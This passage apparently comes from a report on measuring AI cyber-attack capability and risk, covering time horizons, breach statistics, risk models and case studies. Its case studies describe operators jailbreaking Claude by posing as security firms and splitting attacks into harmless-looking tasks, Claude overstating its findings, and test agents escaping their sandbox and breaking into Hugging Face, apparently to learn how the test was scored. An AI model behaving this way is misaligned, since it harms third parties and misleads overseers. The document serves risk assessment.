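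The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, not how long a model can operate alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts work as a thousand-hour task only if each step depends on what the last one revealed, so a thousand one-hour problems that many people could do in parallel don't qualify. In these tests, nobody tries to shut the agent down, and it has no bills to pay while it works.

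By early 2026, models' time horizons were becoming too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks.

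The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be about five hours, or nearly 28. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

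The same proportional increase in human time also adds different amounts of difficulty at different task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Evaluators should account for this when they extrapolate from progress in the early years to month-long operations.

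METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), capabilities continued to grow exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but the models lagged on work that needed judgement. For example, METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

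### Passing the test and doing usable work

METR had already found in 2025 that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. An automatic test covers only the behaviour its author thought to check, while a reviewer also considers whether other people could read, maintain and safely use the program.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. They usually did so because the code was of poor quality or didn't follow the project's conventions.

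Even a smaller rejection rate would greatly shorten the time horizon. If reviewers accept 62.5% of the work that passes the automatic test, an agent has to pass 80% of the time to produce usable work half the time (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). In METR's original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 12-hour horizon for passing tests would become two or three hours for usable work. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, even an agent that always passed would only reach 50%. The true acceptance rate surely varies with the task and the model, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the horizon is to it.

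In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest, on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI's research and writing probably depend more on judgement than most software tasks do.

For some dangerous work, the automatic score is still the better guide. Code used for theft doesn't have to be tidy, and an automatic test can check whether a copied model responds. Human reviewers would mark down a clumsy exploit that works, and so understate the danger. But a model that had to earn money to keep running would need customers to accept its work, and one that had to stay hidden for months could be exposed by careless mistakes that no test had checked for. For earning money and staying hidden, a high automatic score on self-contained tasks probably makes the model look more independent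 than it is.

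## What real attacks show about the assumed starting point

Nearly every cyber test described so far gives the model some help at the start, such as a login, a position inside the network, a named target or a plain instruction to attack. Whether this help exaggerates the danger depends on what real attackers already have or can easily get, and records of actual break-ins offer some evidence of that.

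### How break-ins begin

Exploited software flaws were the most common way into victims' systems in two large annual reviews. The US telecoms company Verizon found that 31% of breaches began this way (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). The figure had been 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. For 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives 32% for exploited flaws, 11% for deceptive phone calls, 10% for access left by an earlier break-in and 6% for deceptive emails. Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, SecurityWeek reports.

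The ranking of entry methods depends partly on which team compiles it. Cisco Talos, another incident-response team, found that phishing was the most common way into the organisations it helped in early 2026.

On these figures, a test that gives the model a password matches the first step of only about one breach in ten. Verizon puts the share at 13%. But attackers also obtain passwords during a breach. According to the password-software company Passwork, credential abuse occurs at some point in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied. A test network with no passwords to steal would therefore be unrealistic too.

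These percentages describe only attacks that succeeded, and nobody has a reliable count of attempts, so evaluators can't use the percentages as the chance of getting in. Mandiant's figures imply that exploited flaws started about five times as many intrusions as deceptive emails did. If attackers also made five times as many attempts with exploits, each attempt would be equally likely to work with either method. If they sent 100 deceptive emails for every attempted exploit, an exploit would be over 500 times as likely to work as an email.

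The figures also come mostly from attackers who got little help from AI. Verizon's data predate the latest models, and its researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". So the two reviews are better evidence about which starting conditions are realistic than about what AI has changed.

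### Buying the first stage

Attackers may be able to buy access to an organisation instead of breaking in themselves. Some criminal groups specialise in gaining footholds at many organisations, then pass them to others who steal data or encrypt files for ransom. Attackers used an earlier break-in to get in in 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, twice the share of the year before, making it the most common method. The median time between the first group's entry and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. One reason, according to SecurityWeek, is that many sellers now install the buyer's malicious software themselves instead of advertising the access on a forum.

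A foothold is often a fair starting condition for a ransomware gang, because the gang can buy access to a victim's network. A model that rarely breaks into a network by itself could therefore still be dangerous to the gang's victims.

The market for access is less useful to other attackers, since a spy with one particular target may find nobody selling access to it. The 22-second handover also suggests standing arrangements between groups that know each other, which a newcomer with a good model might struggle to join. Price matters too, which is why some risk models estimate the attacker's costs at each stage. Footholds also vary in quality. The accidental one in Zero Energy let the models reach protected servers directly, whereas a bought one might be on an ordinary employee's laptop.

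AI is also changing how attackers get access to systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who ran an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. This system and a similar one for GitHub supplied the logins for most of the criminal's confirmed breaches. If only one app in 10,000 contained a working key, the search would yield 180 keys to other people's systems.

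This attacker found ways in before finding victims. A cyber range tests whether a model can enter one preselected target, so its score can understate the threat from such an attacker.

### Who did what in four operations

Real attackers vary widely in how much they leave to the AI. The table compares four operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first, and the company's 2026 review describes the second. The security company Huntress investigated the third, which the consultancy Ankura summarises. Accounts of the fourth come from the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and from OpenAI, whose models carried it out.

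| Operation | Who chose the targets | How the attacker got in | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state espionage, September 2025 | People | The AI found and exploited flaws | Most of the work, from scouting to sorting stolen data | Approved the break-ins, the use of stolen logins and the final theft |
| Russian espionage, disclosed September 2026 | People | Mainly deceptive sign-in requests | Ran the phishing, parts of the intrusions and the sorting of stolen data | Directed the intrusions and adjusted the AI's workflows |
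| Theft from a Windows network, June 2026 | An unknown attacker | A login stolen beforehand | Apparently wrote the script that mapped the network | Apparently ran the attack |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents | Exposed logins and previously unknown flaws | The whole intrusion | Set the agents an unrelated test |

In the Chinese campaign, the operators targeted roughly 30 organisations and, according to Anthropic, broke into a handful. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, then building and using an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

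That share measures how much labour the AI saved, but a few minutes of human judgement may still have decided whether an attack worked. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. AISI saw the same fault in models it tested on RepliBench.

When a person discards false results between stages, the model starts each new stage from sound work, much as it does from a golden solution. Stage tests may therefore predict the success of a supervised attack better than an end-to-end run. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months after this campaign, never finished AISI's 32-step range alone. Testing the weaker models available in September 2025 without human help would probably not have shown what a skilled group could already do with them, although some of the real networks may have been easier than AISI's.

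### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had driven an attack on the company "end to end" and that the company did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack while taking the ExploitGym test with reduced safeguards.

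The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. One agent found 14 working logins that users had exposed in a public dataset. The agents used both logins like these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they went from running code in one small part of those systems to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

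No one gave these agents a foothold or told them to attack the company, but their starting conditions were unusual because they had a huge budget for tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that used more reasoning tried increasingly risky strategies. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

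The number of agents matters too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many attempts failed, so the successful route is closer to the best of hundreds of connected attempts than to a single run on a range, and it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

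An internal research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One Sol agent reproduced a break-in method that another agent had worked out, but got little further. Another used a login from the message board to read protected data. These agents were in effect taking a stage test in which stronger agents had completed the earlier stages. Sol never solved Zero Energy, where it had to do everything itself. A weaker model may therefore be much more useful to an attacker once a stronger model or a person has given it a way in.

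OpenAI argued that the incident shows the abilities AISI measured in simulations "do apply in real-world settings". This is right for the claim that agents can complete a long chain, and the incident is the strongest field evidence available for that claim. Hugging Face is a live company with real defences that nobody had weakened for a test. It caught the intruders only after they had moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and afterwards it changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. During the attack, its defences fell between those of an unwatched range and those of the water company whose staff cut off CISA's testers within minutes.

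Hugging Face was also more exposed to intruders than most companies, because part of its business is to process files that strangers upload. The agents got in through that service.

### When human testers assume a breach

Security testers were being granted footholds before evaluators adopted the practice. Companies that hire people to attack their networks often begin with an "assumed breach", giving the testers a login or a machine inside the network. This saves weeks of trying to get in, and the client still learns what an intruder could reach.

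CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment that began from outside instead, so it includes the steps an assumed breach would have skipped. The US agency's team spent about three months attacking a critical infrastructure organisation, with no prior knowledge of its technology. The team sent deceptive emails to 13 people. One opened the malicious files, but a security control blocked them. The team then got in through a back door it found on a web server, probably left over from earlier security testing. About two weeks later, it had taken over one of the servers that control the organisation's Windows accounts.

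If the team had started from an assumed breach, it would have missed both the control that worked and the back door. It might also have taken a different route, since the web server gave it access to shared files containing passwords and keys, and an employee's laptop might not have. The choice of starting machine therefore partly determines what testers find.

Even in this assessment, the team received help later on. After CISA reported the back door to the organisation, the organisation's defenders removed the team from all but four machines. The two sides then agreed that the defenders would watch without intervening, and the organisation's representatives named the systems to attack next. The team reached some of those systems but never the internal network that held industrial equipment. Like the results from AISI's undefended ranges, the team's later successes show what an intruder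 could reach if no defender intervened.

This arrangement makes sense for the client, who wants to find and repair weaknesses. But an evaluator who assumes a breach when estimating risk has to account for the chance of entry afterwards, and one assessment isn't enough to estimate that chance. CISA's team got in because of a specific mistake on one server, and it is hard to say how many organisations have made a similar one.

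### What the records leave out

Investigators see only detected attacks, and successful attacks are probably more likely to be detected than harmless failures. Suppose 100 groups each attack 30 companies, with a 1% chance of success at each one. About 26 groups will break into at least one company. If investigators learn only about those 26 groups and count all their attacks, they will calculate a success rate of 3.8%, nearly four times the true figure.

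The Chinese campaign partly avoids this problem because Anthropic discovered it through the attackers' use of Claude and could also see the failures. If the "handful" was five out of 30, the success rate was 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 35%. But Anthropic noticed the operators because of their sustained activity. A slower group might have escaped notice, and a group using a downloaded model would have left no records with any developer. Much of what is known about the Hugging Face intrusion comes from OpenAI's transcripts, which would not exist if a criminal had run an open model on rented machines.

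The published cases are also far from typical, and Anthropic says this about its own. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. Cyber ranges concentrate on moving through a network, which few detected attackers were asking Claude to do.

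The few accounts that used Claude to move through networks may matter most. These 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole group. However, the difference is partly a result of how the score is defined, because it counts how much the model contributed to the harm. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had detailed evidence, so the percentages may not hold for all misuse of Claude, let alone of other models.

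Every account comes from someone with an interest in how readers interpret it. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models to defenders, and both argue that defenders need more AI. Mandiant sells help responding to break-ins. Outside checks reduce this problem but don't remove it. The security company CrowdStrike reviewed OpenAI's key findings as a paid adviser. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI also chose which dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information. METR's staff had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

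The accounts also differ on why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's first announcement said they did it to steal test solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, since they already knew how to produce the answers. The difference matters to evaluators who want to know whether a model would attack unprompted, but it doesn't change what the agents were able to do.

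These records can't show how much AI added, because no one repeated the attacks without it. Ankura also describes an AI-assisted extortion attack that spread through a large cloud system in about 72 hours without using new malware or previously unknown flaws. A skilled person could have taken the same steps. The investigators think AI made those steps much faster, which is plausible, but to measure the difference they would need to know how long similar attackers take against similar targets without AI.

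## Risk models that combine stage results with expert judgement

Tests, trials and incident records each cover part of an attack. None of them directly gives the chance that an attacker with AI will succeed, or the harm that would follow. To estimate these, analysts build a risk model. They list the stages of the attack, assign each one a number from test results or expert judgement, and combine the numbers using a rule. The choice of rule can affect the estimate as much as the numbers do.

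### Five rules applied to one intrusion

The table uses the earlier example of an intrusion, in which a model enters a company's network, takes over an administrator's account and encrypts the files. Model A has the same success rates as before, and B and C are invented models for comparison.

| Model | Entry | Administrator account | Encryption | Average | Weakest stage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
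| A | 50% | 40% | 75% | 55% | 40% | 15% |
| B | 5% | 95% | 95% | 65% | 5% | 4.5% |
| C | 90% | 40% | 95% | 75% | 40% | 34% |

Averaging the stage results assumes that strength at one stage can make up for weakness at another, but a model that fails to gain entry can't go on to encrypt anything. The average ranks B above A, even though B would complete the attack less than a third as often.

**The weakest-stage rule** assumes that a single bottleneck decides the outcome. The weakest stage sets a ceiling on the success rate, but the true rate may be far below it. A and C have the same weakest stage, yet C succeeds more than twice as often. The rule is more useful for deciding where to test or defend, if the analyst has a particular attacker in mind. For a criminal who buys access and skips entry, B becomes the most dangerous of the three, with a 90% success rate compared with 30% for A. CSIS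 accordingly recommends that evaluators report who the attacker is, which bottleneck the model weakens, and which human and physical constraints remain.

Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives an overall probability of success that takes every stage into account. This assumes one route, one attempt and rates that are conditional on success at the earlier stages. Stage tests often don't measure these conditional rates.

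**Bayesian network.** A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the variables that point to it. Suppose model A's results hide a difference between companies. At the poorly defended half, its success rates are 80%, 60% and 90%, and at the well-defended half they are 20%, 20% and 60%. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 75%. But a network that includes the quality of the defences gives

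0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 23%

instead of 15%. It also lets analysts revise the estimate as evidence arrives. Once the model has entered a company, the chance that the company is poorly defended rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of taking over an administrator's account rises from 40% to 52%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends the method partly because it can reconcile experts' initial assumptions with later observations.

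The network requires someone to supply many probabilities. A stage that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a table with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries. If experts guess most of them, the network can look more rigorous than a simple product of stage probabilities without being more accurate.

**Cost to the attacker.** Suppose each attempt at entry costs $1,000, each attempt at the administrator's account $3,000 and each attempt at encryption $500. An attacker pays for a stage only after reaching it, so model A's average cost per completed attack is

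(1,000 + 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.2 × 500) / 0.15 ≈ $17,000

If AI cuts the cost of the second stage to $300 without changing any success rate, the total falls to about $8,000. The other four rules would show no change. Estimating cost also helps identify unreliable attacks that are dangerous because each attempt is cheap. For example, at $100 per attempt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs only $2,000 per success on average.

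This calculation assumes that the attacker can try another target after failing, as a ransomware gang can, and can buy whatever it lacks. It can be badly misleading when the attacker needs a material that nobody will sell.

Analysts can also report the scores separately. *FUSE* does this for a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to manipulation and the usefulness of its harmful answers, because the three scores have different units and their sum would be meaningless. Among the twelve commercial models it covers, some with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Separate scores show that difference, but they can't rank two models when each is worse in a different respect, and anyone who has to choose between the models will end up weighting the scores informally.

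### Google DeepMind's search for expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues concentrate on the expensive stages of an attack because they fear that AI will drastically cut the cost of those stages. They propose to track the price of a basket of typical attacks, which they compare to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

The basket contains phishing, malware, denial of service, traffic interception, attacks on databases through web forms (SQL injection), previously unknown flaws, and malicious scripts planted in websites. When the evaluators test a model on an expensive stage, they record measures such as its speed compared with a person's. They hope to eventually combine these measures into a "cost differential score" for each model.

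To check which stages take a lot of work or money, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security specialists about thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The specialists estimated the days of work and direct spending that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers counted any phase that took at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck.

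| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much any single improvement can save. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, or 45% if reconnaissance were free as well. For attackers who already have the skills, attacks will therefore become drastically cheaper only if AI brings large savings at several stages. But an amateur who could not write the malware at any price gains a new ability when AI supplies it.

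The 10% threshold for a bottleneck is low. If all seven phases cost the same, each would take 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The averages also depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the final phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500. All thirteen attacks were exceptionally serious, so each phase's share of the cost may be different for an ordinary theft from a small company.

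Rodriguez and colleagues then gave an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges, with 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers a breakthrough. Models have since improved so much that these scores are only of historical interest.

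The harder problem is using a model's success rate to estimate how much work it would save an expert. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges might save an expert 30% of the work, or almost none if the expert has to check everything it produces. Evaluators need to measure this in timed trials with people, or else rely on judgement.

### SaferAI's nine models

The research organisation SaferAI relied openly on expert judgement and tried to measure the uncertainty in it. For its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), it asked experts about a single stage of an attack on a large corporation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. They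 considered using the basket from Rodriguez and colleagues but found that some of its entries, such as phishing, were only one step of an attack.

Each scenario has the same overall form:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The published example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The researchers used incident data, surveys and expert review to estimate the success rate of each stage when attackers get no useful help from AI. Nine stages can fail, and their most likely success rates range from 50% to 90%. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 6.4% per attempt. Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year would cause about $102 million of harm annually, at about $0.8 million of damage per success.

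To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers linked each uncertain factor to a benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench (which uses real flaws from companies' bug bounty programmes). They described a task from the benchmark and asked experts how often attackers would succeed at the stage if they had an AI that could solve that task and all easier ones. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them.

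Nine human experts did this for the ransomware scenario, which required 50 sets of estimates from each. That was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts. The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario, with the range of the original estimates in brackets.

| Stage | Benchmark | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
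|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | 60% (25–90%) | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 50% (20–90%) | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | BountyBench | 70% (25–90%) | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | Cybench | 65% (50–80%) | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | Cybench | 80% (60–90%) | 82% | 84% |

The researchers did not ask about the other four stages, because attackers already succeed at each of them at least 85% of the time.

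Some links between benchmark and stage are weak. Cybench stands in for moving between machines, though few of its tasks involve several servers. It also stands in for ransom negotiation, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark suits that factor. The slight fall in the second row also suggests a problem, because a more capable AI should not make attackers worse.

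A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the stages by drawing a random value for every factor from its plausible range, calculating the annual harm, and repeating this 100,000 times. All the values in each round came from one expert, so if an expert was pessimistic about several stages, those pessimistic estimates were used together.

The simulation gives a quite different answer from simple multiplication. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely values of the nine stages multiply to about 10%, or under 4% if success also requires the victim to pay. The most likely success rate in the simulation is 1.6%, with a 90% range from 0.4% to 15%. Several stages have a most likely value near the top of a wide range, so most rounds include at least one stage with a much lower value, and one low value is enough to pull down the whole product. A reader who multiplied the best guesses would overstate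 the most likely result several times over. (For expected harm, the relevant figure is the mean of all the rounds, which lies above 1.6% because a minority of rounds are very high.)

The simulated annual harm for this one scenario runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range, with a most likely value of about $100 million. For an AI that solves both benchmarks, it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Leading models have since come close to solving all of Cybench, so the higher estimates are now more relevant for the factors tied to that benchmark.

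AI from late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most in the amateur's invoice fraud. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead already skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which alone can lower an average, so the two decreases are poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

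Human and simulated experts mostly agreed about the stages. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. They disagreed about the number of attackers, how often those attackers would strike and how much damage they would do, with the simulated experts' estimates up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Better stage tests would do little to settle this disagreement, since no stage test measures how many people will take up crime.

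Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They recommend the models for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first, and for showing experts precisely where they disagree. Even comparisons need care, because the models assume that defenders don't respond to AI and that attackers have full access to its capabilities.

### Methods from nuclear safety

The practice of dividing a disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each comes from engineering, where it is called probabilistic risk assessment. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in this way. It used fault trees, which AISI later adapted for RepliBench, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes.

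*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the method does not transfer easily to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates, but they cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also find a route to its goal that its designers never considered, which grid equipment does not do.

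In these risk models, assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The bands avoid false precision but often miss gradual change. If a new model doubled the likelihood of a harm, the estimate would move into the next tenfold band only about three times in ten. Assessors who compared each model only with the one before it could miss several doublings in a row.

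*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed the field, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. It compared SaferAI's approach, which follows particular attacks in detail, with the Bayesian network proposed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which models the wider balance between attackers and defenders to estimate whether risk has passed a set limit. Attack-by-attack models are easier to compare with tests and incidents. The network can represent defences directly, but its arrows can't form loops, so in its standard form it can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

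Jackson and colleagues' main technical criticism is that most risk models treat their factors as independent and seldom justify doing so. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Five factors have 10 pairs that could be related in this way, and ten factors have 45. SaferAI's approach captures part of this dependence, since a stronger AI raises the estimates for several stages at once, but the estimates for two stages linked to the same benchmark may still rise and fall together for other reasons.

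Several participants doubted that complex models are worth building while the data are so poor, because each extra factor requires another guess. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several simpler models and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. If the models' estimates of harm differ but the same defence prevents most of the harm in each, a government can still act on that result. Matching results are only reassuring if the models have different sources, because two models built on the same benchmarks and the same experts could easily share a mistake.

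Analysts can't check these models against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. They can test how much the result changes when they vary each input, which shows where an error would matter but not whether there is one. They also can't model every kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may in effect give a lower bound on total risk, which makes them more suitable for comparing defences than for declaring a system safe.

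### How dividing a question changes the answer

Experts find it hard to allow for what a model leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and a final branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of failures to that final branch. People who saw a tree with three of the main branches removed assigned it about 14%, when the figure should have risen to about 47%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

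A diagram of ways into a network probably has a similar effect. If it lists phishing, stolen passwords and software flaws, experts may give too little weight to other routes, such as the forgotten back door that CISA's testers used to get in.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. The judged probability of hypothesis A over its alternative B depends on the support, s, that each description brings to mind:

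P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, naming them usually increases the support, so s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Tversky and Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%.

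More than nine in ten deaths were natural, so the longer list of natural causes made people's estimates more accurate. But when the researchers divided unnatural deaths into accidents, homicides and others, people's estimate of the unnatural share rose from 32% to 53%, which was less accurate. A more detailed list of attack routes will therefore tend to raise experts' estimates of the danger, whether or not their original estimates were too low.

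Fault trees of this kind list alternatives, any one of which is enough to produce the outcome. Lists of requirements tend to push estimates down instead. Someone can make almost any outcome look improbable by naming enough steps that it supposedly needs, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination.

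Yudkowsky gives three reasons for the error. People don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have already succeeded, which would often mean that the world is different from what they expected. They are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. And they overlook other routes to the same outcome. The reluctance alone can make the final estimate much too low. If nine stages each have a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all nine is 39%, but an expert who cautiously puts each stage at 80% will arrive at 13%.

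There is also good evidence that people make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on a single draw from a bag that was half red. The single draw was the better bet, with a 50% chance of winning against 48%. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A vivid story in which an AI helps a terrorist from first idea to final release may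 likewise seem more plausible than it is.

These findings are consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the exact odds of each draw but misjudged the odds of the whole sequence. Silver multiplied correctly, but the odds he gave each step were doubtful. An intuitive estimate for a whole chain can therefore be too high while a product of cautious guesses is too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

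Defenders of decomposition can also reply that some outcomes do require many difficult steps, and that calling an estimate a fallacy doesn't show it is wrong. One surprising election doesn't show that either, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. A critic should have to identify which step's probability is too low or which route is missing. Yudkowsky's first complaint can be addressed by asking experts to estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, as Murray and colleagues did. They did less to address his third complaint, because each of their scenarios follows one main path.

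The best safeguard is to compare the product of the stage estimates with records of complete attacks, which Murray and colleagues' ransomware model allows in two ways. When they scaled up the model's ransom payments to an assumed 3,000 criminals, they got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The number of successful attacks fits less well. At 200 attempts a year and a 6.4% success rate, a ten-person gang would succeed about 13 times, while the researchers' own reading of the incident data suggests 30 to 40 successes. The success rate may be too low, as Yudkowsky would predict, or gangs may make more attempts than the model assumes. Either change would correct the total, but a higher success rate would leave less room for AI to improve it, at most fivefold from 20% compared with more than fifteenfold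 from 6.4%.

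## How developers turn test results into threshold decisions

The high end of SaferAI's estimate of the harm from one kind of ransomware was 200 times the low end, but a developer about to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer. Several developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. From test results, a developer can conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, that it has, or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The same test may provide strong evidence for one of these conclusions but weak evidence for another.

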